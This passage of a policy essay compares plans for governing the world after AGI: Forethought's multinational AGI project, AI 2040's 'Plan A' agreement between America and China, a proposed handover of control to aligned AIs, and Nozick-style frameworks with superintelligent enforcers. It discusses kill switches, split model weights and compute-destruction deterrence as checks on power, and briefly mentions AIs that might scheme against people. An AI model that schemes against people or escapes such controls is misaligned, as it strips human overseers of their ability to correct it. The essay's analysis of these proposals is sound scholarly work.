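The arithmetic is right. The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, roughly a tenth of humanity. But the result depends on counting in multiples of ten rather than counting people:

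| People represented | Orders of magnitude above one ruler | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | almost none |
| 100 | 2 | almost none |
| 100 million | 8 | 1.25% |
| 760 million (the nine founders) | 8.9 | 9.5% |
| 8 billion | 9.9 | 100% |

In the middle column, replacing a dictator with a ruling committee of a hundred counts as a slightly larger gain than increasing the number of people represented from a hundred million to eight billion.

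Forethought is measuring the variety of moral views among those in charge, because it thinks a good future will need compromises between different views. Counting people in multiples of ten makes some sense for this. If one person in a thousand holds some view, a random hundred million people will include about 100,000 who hold it, so adding billions more won't introduce it. But the nine founding countries aren't a random sample. Hinduism has over a billion followers, and very few of them live there. A view can also be present but have too few votes to affect any compromise.

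The last column is the relevant one for judging who authorised the government. A farmer in Bangladesh has no vote under either a dictator or a coalition of rich democracies. The coalition is much less likely to be cruel to her, which is a good reason to prefer it, but that doesn't mean she or her government agreed to it.

Forethought also points out that most beings whose interests matter, including future people, animals and perhaps digital minds, would have no vote in a global democracy either. But unlike future people, Bangladesh exists now, so the founders could ask for its consent and would be choosing not to.

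### The survey

Forethought's most controversial argument is that a global democracy might choose authoritarian rule. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of having a strong leader or the armed forces govern their country. In the countries most likely to join the project, only 31% did.

The figures appear to come from a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, but 64% seems high compared with Pew's own summary. In the median country, 26% of people approved of a strong leader who could ignore parliament and the courts, and 15% approved of military rule. Forethought probably weighted each country by population. India, where large majorities approved of both, would then make up about two fifths of the total. Weighting by population is reasonable for estimating how a world electorate might vote, but the 24 countries surveyed contain less than half of the world's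 people and don't include China, Russia or any Arab country.

The answers are also weak evidence of how people would vote on a world government, because someone in Delhi who wants a strong Indian leader may not want a strong foreign one. In the median country, 77% also called representative democracy a good system, so many people evidently approved of both. Even in the countries Forethought would trust with the project, the figure for a strong leader was 31%. Democracies let a province keep its vote when many of its residents admire strong leaders.

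### Votes that don't follow people

Forethought rejects giving each country one vote because each citizen of a small country would have far more power than an American. It estimates that about 100 countries would have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. The number is closer to 60 among members of the United Nations, which still supports the objection.

One person, one vote fails because a country could gain votes by increasing its population. After AGI, it might be able to do this very quickly, with artificial wombs and robot carers or by creating digital citizens. Suppose a coalition has two members, one with 100 million people and the other with 300 million. If the smaller one starts doubling its population every year, it will have 400 million people after two years and win every vote from then on.

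Fixing each country's share of the votes prevents this. The two countries keep the quarter and three quarters they started with. But after ten years the growing country has about 102 billion people sharing its quarter, so each has about a thousandth of the voting weight that a citizen there had at the start. If the other country's population hasn't changed, its 300 million people can outvote 102 billion.

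This result would be outrageous if the new citizens were people like us, but unimportant if they were programs with no interests of their own. Fixing each country's share of the votes therefore means deciding in advance whether digital minds deserve equal representation, although Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) lists the rights of AIs among the questions that nobody is yet wise enough to settle. A limit on how fast a country's votes can grow could stop a takeover without freezing the shares. With a limit of 2% a year, for example, a country's votes would rise by at most about 22% in ten years, which would give the other members time to respond.

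Forethought recognises that fixed shares could become badly disproportionate, and gives this as another reason to make the arrangement temporary. But the people who benefit from old shares usually get to vote on the new ones. The almost empty English borough of Old Sarum elected two members of Parliament until 1832, while Manchester elected none. Parliament changed this only after riots and a threat to create enough new lords to outvote the old ones, and riots would put less pressure on a project that controlled all the world's weapons.

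The draft treaty doesn't start from equal voting shares either. The eight smaller founders together have more people than the United States but less than a third as many votes. On average, an American would have about four times the voting weight of a citizen of another founding country.

### What outsiders would get

Countries that fear subjection might steal the AI, bomb its data centres or rush to build their own. Forethought therefore wants outsiders to gain from the project and be credibly assured that it won't violate their sovereignty. Under the draft treaty, countries "in good standing" would get cheap but restricted access to the AI, a share of the profits, a fair share of newly valuable resources, and a promise that nobody would use AI against their sovereignty. In return, they would have to refrain from attacking members and from training very large models without permission.

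A country that broke these rules would lose all AI-related trade, which would include almost everything for sale if AI did nearly all the world's work. The project itself would decide which countries were in good standing, as one of its major decisions. Its promise to respect sovereignty would be valuable, but outsiders could not enforce it once the project no longer feared them.

Some founders would also be choosing under pressure. Forethought expects them to join because they might otherwise lose all influence over AGI, and perhaps over their own future. It suggests that they could first threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment from the United States, which would at least let them bargain while they still had leverage.

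### A dominant member that gave up its majority

Forethought's model for a temporary arrangement is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Congress set up a company called COMSAT in 1962 to build the network with other countries. Two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. American officials had kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks, partly because they expected those countries to demand one vote each.

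The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, because it made the most international telephone calls, and the rules kept its share from ever falling below 50.5%. Important decisions needed a further 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. On some questions the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, which prevented the Europeans from blocking a decision forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

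The allies accepted American control because the interim agreements promised new negotiations. These began in 1969 and produced permanent agreements that took effect in 1973. The new terms cut the American share of the votes from a majority to at most 40%, took management of the network away from COMSAT and made it easier for members to set up regional systems.

The United States had good reasons to accept losing its majority. Early control had let it choose the type of satellite. That choice mattered most to it because it wanted to reach poor countries before the Soviet Union did. Everyone expected its technological lead to shrink, which would strengthen the Europeans' position. It also needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory. Losing the majority didn't endanger Americans, since their armed forces had separate satellites for secret communications.

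The United States' lead would grow under the conditions that would turn an AGI project into a world government. Forethought accepts that the United States might then be less willing to trade later influence for early control, and leaves open whether anyone could enforce an agreement against a member with a decisive strategic advantage. The United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because companies in Taiwan and the Netherlands make equipment it can't yet replace. But those allies would lose much of their bargaining power once the United States had enough chips or could make its own.

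### Whether the interim government could be made to leave

Forethought argues for temporary institutions because it expects people to design a much better world government once they have had more time to think and AGI to help them. In support, it quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution should expire after 19 years and that enforcing it for longer was "an act of force and not of right". Forethought's draft treaty requires permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner.

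The draft doesn't provide for a missed deadline. Suppose the project builds AGI in 2035, and by 2040 the members haven't agreed on permanent terms. The United States suggests they keep talking and leave the existing rules in place, as Intelsat's members did for four years. The other founders object, but amending the treaty and enforcing it are both major decisions, which need two thirds of the votes, so the United States can block either with its 52%.

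Forethought's draft treaty also gives the founding countries some physical protection. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the AI's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and split them so that decoding them would require two thirds of the founders. These safeguards would protect the founders much better than promises, and early in the project they might well stop the United States from taking over.

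By 2040 the objecting countries might be unable or unwilling to switch the AI off. It would be running their hospitals and power grids too, so a shutdown would hurt their own citizens as much as anyone. American soldiers could disconnect the off switches on American soil. Splitting the weights protects only a stored model, because a running copy has already been decoded, and engineers who had built one superintelligence could probably build another.

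These protections also guard only against a founder that betrays the rest. If all nine decided to stay in charge for another twenty years, they could amend the treaty themselves. The nine-tenths of humanity outside the founding countries would have no switch and could only hope that the founders disagreed with one another.

The founders could instead build the expiry date into the AI, so that it stopped obeying the interim board on that day. Forethought thinks AGI could enforce commitments indefinitely, and the same technique could enforce a commitment to end the board's rule. But if the AI stopped working, people who depended on it would beg the board to extend its rule. If it began obeying another body, the founders would already have chosen the permanent government. They would also need to stop anyone from training a replacement without the expiry date.

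A more promising approach would be to make the project less dominant before the deadline. Forethought suggests that America's allies could build more data centres and make more of the most advanced chips themselves. Countries could also use the time to build defences that didn't depend on the project. They might then be able to insist on new terms in 2040, much as the Europeans could in 1969.

This would weaken the monopoly that Forethought wants the project to have. Forethought favours a monopoly, at least for a short time, because a developer without close rivals could pause for months when the technology became dangerous and still keep its lead. If other countries became strong enough to make the project step down, some of them might also be strong enough to race it.

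## AI 2040 and its agreement without a decision procedure

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), subtitled "Plan A", recommends almost the opposite of Forethought's temporary monopoly. In its scenario, rival countries catch up with the leader and hold one another to a slow pace, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend Plan A, though they call it only the "least bad plan we currently know of". They had said that AI 2027's happier ending was not a recommendation. Plan A is also partly a forecast. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), America makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries behave as they naturally would and try to thwart America when they have a reason to. Alexander wrote small parts of the scenario but speaks only for himself.

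The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it. By August, he had changed his estimate of how likely governments were to adopt it, according to Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws*.

### Chips, inspectors and data centres in Mongolia

In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election. The next president could race ahead, slow down by a few months while keeping America's lead, sabotage China's AI programme, agree with China to shut down AI development, or choose Plan A, which is to agree with China to continue it slowly.

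Both countries declare their computing power and stop all new training while they negotiate, then take joint control of the chip supply. Alexander thinks this part is easy because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. The two governments tell these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. Most existing chips sit in data centres too big to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others, so AI 2040 expects the governments to find 98.5% of them. It calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

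In AI 2040, data centres that answer customers' questions stay private, but those that train new models publish everything they do and have inspectors from several countries working inside them. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this openness would help companies in other countries catch up. He wants the leading companies spread over several countries because, if they were all in one, its government could nationalise them and leave "one man" in control of every advanced AI.

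The agreement might still collapse, perhaps in a conflict over Taiwan. By then the world could have a hundred times as much computing power as at the start of the deal, and Kokotajlo guesses that AI research would go about ten times faster. A renewed race would be far more dangerous. Plan A therefore makes sure that the new data centres won't outlast the deal. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's machines, or each could build its data centres where its rival can easily reach them. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes a passage in which China builds in Canada and America builds in Mongolia. If the deal ended, America and Canada would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy them first. The scenario calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

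Vitalik Buterin, whose comments Zvi Mowshowitz collects in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, considers this safer than most ways of stopping AI. Between two and five actors could each cause a "global compute winter", but none could switch off its enemies' machines and keep its own running. That makes the power hard to use for domination, but those who hold it still have power over everyone else. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036, and people live on a dividend from the AI economy. Two leaders who fell out could end much of that economy, including the parts other countries relied on.

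The host countries, Canada and Mongolia, would take a particular risk, because they are chosen in the scenario as places where the rival could easily intervene. In return, they would receive money, jobs and a share in the new economy. Kyle Corbitt, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres on those terms. Both countries could hold an election about it, but Mongolia has about three and a half million people and lies between China and Russia, so it might not feel free to refuse.

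### What the Consortium decides

AI 2040 calls the participating countries the Consortium. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country regulates its own companies and everyone can check what the others are doing, but there is no single global regulator.

The Consortium nevertheless makes decisions that affect the whole world. It keeps AIs that are good at AI research away from the public, inspects the robot workforce, and in the mid-2030s stops making AI more capable once the best systems match top human experts. Its members also confine AI-driven growth to closely monitored zones and limit their economies to doubling each year at most. Alexander explains that they would want this cap because, if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, America's economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years, and America could easily crush China.

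A body that limits how fast every large economy may grow has some of the powers of a government. In the discussion in *Pause at least after unipolarity*, one participant hopes that a "peacefully assembled Plan A coalition" will go further and establish something like a worldwide monopoly on violence, while respecting countries' sovereignty on everything except military matters and more powerful AI. Such a coalition would probably be a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

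Alexander calls the countries other than America and China "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They promise to follow the rules, and in return they get data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. He says their participation is a nice gesture but isn't strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI. As the scenario is worded, they have a little more influence than that, because the Consortium bans whatever a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers unsafe. But Alexander's phrase is closer to what happens in the scenario when America and China disagree.

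### A phone call in 2031

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique from July 2026, quotes the scenario's account of a dispute. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results with "continual learning", which would let an AI pick up new skills on the job. Because all research is open, the whole world notices. The technique could be worth a fortune, but it would undermine the safety rules, since regulators examine a model before its release and this kind would keep changing afterwards. Chinese regulators think it's fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The President calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi finally agrees to a ban if America accepts one too.

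The critique calls Plan A half a deal. The plan explains in detail how each side would inspect and destroy the other's computers, but not how the two would settle a disagreement before it got that far. Agreements normally leave fewer matters to be settled by threats. Even the Security Council, where any of five countries can block anything important, has a rule for determining whether a resolution has passed.

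The critic's own example is the World Trade Organization, which was meant to let countries settle disputes by something other than strength, and did so for more than two decades. The United States then blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and in 2019 the appeal body became unable to hear cases. A procedure can't bind a great power that no longer accepts it, though this one had settled many disputes by then.

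According to the critique, the agreement has no decision procedure because any rule that suited America would be unacceptable to China, and vice versa. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman similarly says of the whole bargain that two countries can both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the limits, who inspects military sites and who gets the profits.

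### Forty-five, thirty-five and twenty

Suppose the Consortium did count votes. The United States has 45, China has 35, and all other countries vote as a bloc with 20. The table shows which combinations could pass a ban under two possible rules.

| Who supports the ban | Votes | Simple majority | Both large powers must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 80 | Passes | Passes |
| United States and everyone else | 65 | Passes | Fails |
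| China and everyone else | 55 | Passes | Fails |
| Any one of the three alone | 45 or fewer | Fails | Fails |

Under a simple majority, any two of the three can win together but none can win alone, so all three have the same power, although America has more than twice as many votes as the bloc. An American president would have to tell Congress that China and a group of smaller countries could ban something American companies depended on, by 55 votes to 45. China would have even more reason to object, because many of the other countries are American allies and China could expect to lose 65 to 35 often.

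If both large powers must agree, neither can be outvoted. But the bloc's 20 votes then never matter, because America and China have 80 votes when they agree and nothing can pass when they disagree. India and Brazil would therefore be promising to obey rules made by two foreign governments.

This second rule also doesn't settle the dispute of 2031. If both powers must agree to a ban, China can go ahead with continual learning no matter how frightened the Americans are. If both must agree before anyone tries a new technique, either country can block any of the other's discoveries that it dislikes. Each country would prefer whichever version protected its own research, and they would have to choose one before they signed.

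Power is equal under a simple majority only if about 190 countries also vote together. If they split, America needs just over a quarter of their votes to win, and China needs more than three quarters.

The weights would also change over time. Suppose bargaining power were proportional to the size of each economy. If the American economy grew by 150% in one year while all others, including China's, doubled, America's share would rise from 45% to just over 50%, enough to outvote the rest of the world. The cap on growth would prevent this if every economy grew at the maximum rate, but the members voting on the cap would know how it affected the weight of their own votes.

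### Allies without a voting rule

Kokotajlo replied beneath the critique that the authors had debated how much structure to include and still thought they had got it right. He said they would gladly add a better system than bargaining between powerful states if someone proposed one, and might work on one themselves later. He argued that even without one, open research and the threat of mutual destruction would be a significant improvement on the present.

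He told Rodriguez that he expects Plan A to look more like the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War than like a treaty that leaders sign before going home. The two countries coordinated constantly, although they had been close to enemies before the war and the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. Under Plan A, hundreds of officials on each side would talk all the time and, in effect, fight the same war.

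The comparison is good evidence that countries can work together without trust or a voting rule. But the wartime allies had a visible enemy and needed to cooperate for only about four years. After Germany's defeat, the disagreements they had postponed helped start the Cold War. The allies also made decisions for other countries. At Yalta in 1945, the American, British and Soviet leaders settled Poland's eastern border without a Polish representative present.

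The critic answered that the loose structure would keep governments from signing. An official in Washington or Beijing would be giving a rival the means to wreck the economy, in exchange for protection against a danger much harder to picture. The rival might use that power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China might calculate that it depended less on AI chips than America did and would gain an advantage if everyone lost them. It might also worry about what an unstable American president would do.

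The critic pointed out that nuclear deterrence has an advantage here because radar can show whether missiles are on their way. Under Plan A, the equivalent warning might be a divided expert panel's conclusion that someone was probably building something dangerous.

Kokotajlo and the critic are partly answering different questions, since Plan A could be better than an uncontrolled race and still be something no government would sign. A modest rule might make it easier to accept. Each large power and other countries would choose members of a panel that could suspend a new technique for six months. The suspension would then lapse unless both powers renewed it. In 2031, this would have given researchers time to test continual learning, and China would have risked a delay rather than a permanent loss. America might still think six months was too short, and the two countries would have to agree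 on the panel.

The Consortium would need to make such decisions constantly. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new training method. The company's AI seems subtly smarter, though the usual tests don't show it. The American regulator has 200 staff, a quarter of whom took the job because an ocean data centre was harming fish. By the time its talks with India make progress, European and American companies have probably copied the method. The President is busy with a war in the Middle East and a speech about the fish when later tests suggest that the method makes AIs more likely to scheme against people.

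The commenter would rather have governments destroy the factories that make advanced chips, because it is easier to check whether a factory exists than whether an idea is dangerous. Kokotajlo said this might be as good as Plan A or better. It would also need fewer decisions, because the two powers would only have to agree on one enormous thing and then enforce it. AI 2040's main argument against a complete stop is that treaties don't last, so it would be better for superintelligence to arrive while the agreement still works than in a chaotic race after it fails.

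A voting rule between governments would not protect people from their own government. According to the critique, Plan A lets the equivalent of 100,000 advanced chips serve customers under a guarantee that nobody stores their conversations. Another 100 million chips would offer partial privacy, and 100 billion would offer none, so about one chip in a million would be fully private. America and China could each destroy the other's computers over a breach of the research rules, but nothing similar punishes a government that breaks its promise of privacy. One commenter asked why two governments able to agree on Plan A wouldn't agree on a version without the privacy protections. Kokotajlo answered that power can be more or less concentrated, and that a group of governments, some of them real democracies, would be far less bad than a single global dictator. He had already told the critic that the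 plan would still work with far more private computing, and that most of the alternatives would lead to worse surveillance.

### Passing the torch

During the pause in the 2030s, enormous numbers of expert-level AIs work on alignment, the problem of reliably giving AI the goals its makers intend. If they fail, the pause can continue indefinitely. In the scenario, they succeed, and humans hand over to AIs in 2040.

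Alexander describes this as handing over the "sovereignty layer" of government while humans keep the "policy layer". The American president and China's leader would still make everyday decisions, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them if someone seized power and tried to use them. AI 2040 itself uses the term "handoff", which sounds broader, and one of its authors wrote under the announcement that by then people should mostly be leaving even the hard philosophical questions to the AIs.

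Alexander's two layers would be difficult to keep apart. Tännsjö asked who would decide whether closing coal plants was a question about the climate or about energy, and the same problem arises with weapons. If two people each claim to have won an American election and order the armed forces to remove the other, an AI with the final say over force has to decide which of them is president. An AI guarding Portugal's government in 1974 would have had to stop the officers who overthrew the dictatorship, or decide that their coup was a good one. And if China's AI protected the government against every revolt, the Communist Party might never have to fear its people again.

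The handover would also remove the only way out of the agreement. Until 2040, America or China can leave if it is willing to lose its new data centres. This option belongs mainly to great powers, but it gives them some protection against a Consortium that goes wrong. Alexander lists the collapse of the deal among the dangers that the handover would end. To end that danger, the AIs would have to be able to stop a government from breaking the deal.

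He writes that "we" will hand over these powers once "we're very certain" that the AIs are aligned. If the Consortium made this decision the way it makes others, "we" would mean the governments with the most bargaining power. Most people would have to take the experts' word that the AIs were aligned. Richard Ngo, who helped to criticise the scenario while the team was writing it, wanted a slower handover, and Mowshowitz says the authors would prefer one too. Alexander thinks that after the handover the AIs could wait until 2100 to build superintelligence, if they needed that long to be sure it was safe.

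### Galaxies for sale

Later in AI 2040's epilogue, delegates with superintelligent assistants negotiate a "cosmic treaty" to divide up space. Alexander says the authors kept this out of the main text because they worried that discussing which type of auction to use for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

The treaty protects certain universal rights and distributes claims on space widely among the people then alive, who may sell them. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to allowing these sales, because someone who owned little on Earth might trade a galaxy for a house while a billionaire bought thousands of galaxies. The epilogue accepts that the wealthy would end up in control and that other people would form a permanent underclass, though a rich one by today's standards.

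The essay argues that this would be much worse than having fewer luxuries. A mind needs energy to keep running, so someone with a thousand galaxies could live roughly a thousand times as long as someone with one. As a precedent, it cites Russia in the 1990s, where the state gave citizens vouchers for shares in state-owned companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy.

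The essay suggests banning the sale of these claims, as most countries ban the sale of organs. The scenario's supplement on space mentions only a waiting period before people could sell, and calls even that somewhat paternalistic. A defender of free sale could add that a poor family might reasonably prefer a house now to a galaxy it would never visit. The essay replies that we already stop people from selling themselves into slavery, even if they are willing.

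It also suggests dividing only the nearest thousand light-years at first and leaving each further shell for a later decision. That first region would lie entirely within our galaxy, and the next shell alone would have seven times its volume, so later decisions would cover nearly everything. The supplement discusses a similar scheme, with 10% of resources shared out at once, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium. A commenter warned that people might copy themselves to get more shares in the later rounds.

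The essay's author would still be grateful for the future in AI 2040, which is better than at least 95% of the outcomes they expect. *On owning galaxies* finds it unimaginative to suppose that property rights would survive the arrival of superintelligence, so the claims might mean nothing. If property rights did survive, something would have to enforce them across space, perhaps the guardian AIs that Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* considers.

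### On behalf of people not yet born

Everyone alive in 2040 could in principle vote on the handover and the cosmic treaty, but people born afterwards would have to live with the result, and they might eventually outnumber the voters many times over.

People do make decisions for those who can't yet speak for themselves. A guardian may consent to an operation that a baby needs to survive, but may not promise her in marriage or sign away her inheritance. The operation can't wait until she is old enough to be asked, and it leaves her free to make her own choices later.

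Letting an AI block nuclear missiles could pass this test. Almost anyone born in 2100 would be glad that someone had prevented a nuclear war in 2045, much as Dworkin's unconscious patient would be glad of the transfusion. Dividing up the galaxies fails the test, because nobody would die if the galaxies stayed unowned for another century. Forethought recommends delaying decisions about space for similar reasons.

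Dworkin's patient, however, can dismiss the doctor when he wakes up. To give later generations the same right, the founders would have to make the handover reversible. But if a lawful government could take the missiles back from the AI, a dictator who captured the government could too.

One solution would be to make it slow to take them back. The AI might return control only after large majorities in most countries had voted for it twice, ten years apart. A dictator couldn't use this rule to get the missiles overnight, but a generation that had changed its mind could still regain control by waiting. The rule would work only if the AI was willing to give up power when people asked, and the founders would have to be sure of that before the handover, because they couldn't correct the AI afterwards.

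Even regular votes might not give newcomers much of a say. Thomas Jefferson's proposal that constitutions expire after 19 years depended on the people who wrote them dying. Alexander thinks humanity will probably have conquered ageing by 2100. If nobody died and the population grew by 1% a year, people born after the handover would become a majority in about 70 years. At 0.1%, it would take nearly 700 years. They could then change the laws, but the voters of 2040 would still own the galaxies.

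## Many self-governing societies under one enforcer

AI 2040's voters would decide a great deal for people not yet born. An alternative is to decide as little as possible and let people sort themselves into many societies under a central authority that enforces only a few rules. This would also answer Walzer's fear that a world state would leave no room for variety. The best-known version comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Its main argument is that a state may protect people from force, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts, but nothing more.

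### Worlds that anyone can leave

Nozick starts with a thought experiment in which you can imagine any world and live in it, with whatever inhabitants you choose, but each of them can also imagine a world and leave yours for it. If you make yourself an absolute monarch and exploit everyone, your subjects will move to a world that contains all of them except you. A world lasts only if no group in it would do better by leaving to form its own world. Nozick calls a world that everyone is free to leave an "association" and a world that some inhabitants are not allowed to leave an "east-berlin".

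He has to add a rule against cheating, because otherwise you could imagine people who wanted nothing more than to be your slaves and so would never leave.

In the book's last chapter, *A Framework for Utopia*, Nozick says the nearest thing in real life is a wide range of communities that people can join if the members accept them and leave if they wish. He doubts that one kind of society could be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Buddha. Even if one were, he doesn't think anybody could work out what it was just by planning it. He would rather let people try communities out, so that the bad ones lose members and others copy the good ones.

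A community can be as strict as it likes. It can ban books, or share all income and expel anyone who refuses to share. Nozick concludes that socialists have no reason to object to his framework, since they can found socialist communities inside it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he later observed that only about 6% of Israeli adults had chosen to live on a kibbutz, and suspected that socialists are tempted to impose their ideal because they expect too few volunteers.

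The central authority stops communities from invading one another, settles disputes they can't settle peacefully, and enforces each person's right to leave. Nozick admits this last job is complicated. Someone leaving may owe the community for an education, be abandoning a family, or be escaping a punishment, and somebody has to decide what they may take with them. Somebody also has to make sure children learn what other communities exist. On how to choose and control the authority, he says he has "nothing special to add" to the standard literature on federations and checks and balances.

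### A wizard's archipelago

Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) turns a similar idea into a story. A wizard reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a free ship to any group that wants to found a colony there. Conservative Christians, social justice activists, and dieters who don't want their colleagues to leave doughnuts around each get an island.

The wizard then sets up a united government, UniGov, with an army. UniGov prevents wars, stops islands from harming one another indirectly (by emitting carbon, for instance), and blocks media that an island doesn't want to receive. Anyone who wants to leave an island can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free flight out. If the islanders use any coercion to keep someone from leaving, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". Every child must also take a class, taught by a UniGov representative, about the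 other islands and how to reach them.

Alexander wants to avoid arguments he considers endless, such as whether gay marriage or home schooling indirectly harms society. In the archipelago, people who disagree about such questions can live apart. But UniGov's power over indirect harm would bring some of these arguments back. If one island used antibiotics carelessly and bred resistant bacteria that spread to its neighbours, UniGov would have to decide how much carelessness was too much.

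Alexander also doubts that a right to leave does as much as its supporters hope, and asks, "What if we held an exit rights party, and nobody came?" Americans can move between fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, but few move for political reasons, because they have homes, friends, families and jobs.

Nozick sees part of this problem. It is harsher to tell someone to leave a community that has changed around them than to tell them not to join it. He suggests that people could insist on a contract that promises compensation for changes, which would help them pay to leave. That would help those who joined as adults, but someone born in the community never had a chance to negotiate.

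The wizard is convenient because he is powerful enough to found a government without a war, and he doesn't want to rule. Alexander doesn't offer the archipelago as a practical plan, and he points out that we have no vast frontier of unsettled land.

### Open borders and strong cultures

In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) applies Nozick's framework to a world after AGI. He considers the framework arguably the closest thing to a consensus about a good future among effective altruists, AI alignment researchers and related groups. He sorts possible futures by how well cultures keep their character and how easily people and ideas move between them.

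| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cultures keep their character | Sealed societies that nobody can leave | Many societies with free movement |
| Cultures lose their character | Lasting stagnation everywhere | One culture absorbs the others |

Ramsahoye wants many societies with free movement, but AI could make this hard to maintain. It could write propaganda tailored to each person's weaknesses, and societies might close their borders to defend themselves. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one part of the paper, points out that these barriers also trap the people inside. A filter that stops hostile propaganda can also stop letters from a daughter who has left. Aggarwal thinks a good outcome depends on defences being selective, and says nobody knows yet whether they can be.

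Ramsahoye proposes a democratic world federation that guarantees people the freedom to leave, enter and found societies. A right to enter would be hard to combine with strong cultures. If a village of 500 vegans had to admit 600 meat-eaters, the newcomers could outvote the vegans and open a butcher's shop. Nozick avoids this problem by letting communities turn people away, and in Alexander's story only the capital has to take everyone.

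The federation is supposed to form through voluntary cooperation, but Ramsahoye allows exceptions. The federation might need to "dismantle", without violence, a society that traps its members. If defences against aggressive persuasion failed, it might have to exclude or even eliminate cultures that try to impose their values on everyone. Nozick did not object to missionaries who only persuade people, but Ramsahoye's federation would have to decide when persuasion by a very capable AI became an invasion. It might rule against a religion that sincerely wanted to save everyone.

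Ramsahoye counts it as a lesser moral catastrophe if different societies lasted forever without some process that kept only the most morally advanced, so he doesn't want variety for its own sake either. Nozick would let people select societies by choosing where to live. If the federation selected them instead, someone would have to rank the societies by how morally advanced they are.

### A guard on every spacecraft

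Space could provide the frontier that Alexander says we lack, but it is too big for a central government. If one colony conquered another in a distant galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years. Forethought mentions an estimate that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months.

In August 2026 Forethought therefore developed an idea from AI 2040's supplement on space. Every spacecraft that leaves the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to enforce a universal code wherever it went. The name comes from Nozick's "nightwatchman state". The code has three rules:

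- Respect property rights. Otherwise colonists might race to claim stars, and burn up much of what they claimed to go faster.
- Don't destroy the universe. Some physicists' theories allow for vacuum decay, which would destroy everything in a bubble that grows at the speed of light. Forethought cites an estimate of about 25% that someone could trigger it deliberately.
- Don't create astronomical suffering. If defence is easier than attack in space, other colonies couldn't stop a cruel one.

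The argument for guarding every colony depends on how many there might be. A million star systems in each of a billion galaxies would make 10¹⁵ colonies. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance of going badly wrong, about a million would. The nightwatchmen would also have to be extraordinarily reliable, because Forethought wants the expected number of failures, over all colonies and all time, to be well below one.

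Each nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage over its colony. It would check how the colony used its computers, probably monitor every large factory, and let no spacecraft leave without a copy of itself aboard. It could also enforce contracts between people in different star systems, who would otherwise struggle to tell whether the other side had kept its word. It might collect taxes for public goods, which Nozick's state may not do. Otherwise the colonists could govern themselves however they wished.

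This allows a huge variety of societies, including some that Nozick's authority would forbid, because the code doesn't include a right to leave. A dictator who ruled ten million people cruelly might not break any of the three rules, since Forethought describes astronomical suffering as many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming. The nightwatchman apparently wouldn't intervene, even though the dictator's colony would be an east-berlin.

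A stricter rule would protect more people but require finer judgments. A reader's comment on *AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario's space supplement as saying it might take a superintelligence to work out exactly what a ban on torture and slavery should cover.

### Borders and starting shares

An authority that stops invasions has to know where the borders are. If a community splits and both halves claim its reservoir, the winner would depend on whether the authority favors the larger half, the older families or whoever lives nearest. The losing half would call the decision theft, and if it tried to take the reservoir back, the other half would call that an invasion.

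The authority also has to decide what each community starts with. Alexander's islands are empty, though the first colonists could still take the best harbours. On Earth, almost all the land already has an owner, often because someone's ancestors took it by force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nozick never spelled out how people first come to own things. He thought that correcting old injustices might require rough payments from the groups that had gained by them to the groups that had lost.

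People without land or money can't found a community, even if they are free to leave the one they live in. Alexander accepts this when discussing racial segregation, and suggests reparations and taxes on wealthier communities to support poorer ones. To make the start fair, the authority might therefore have to redistribute wealth on an enormous scale before limiting itself to a minimal role. AI 2040's plan to divide up space raises the same problem on a larger scale.

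### A valley without outside books

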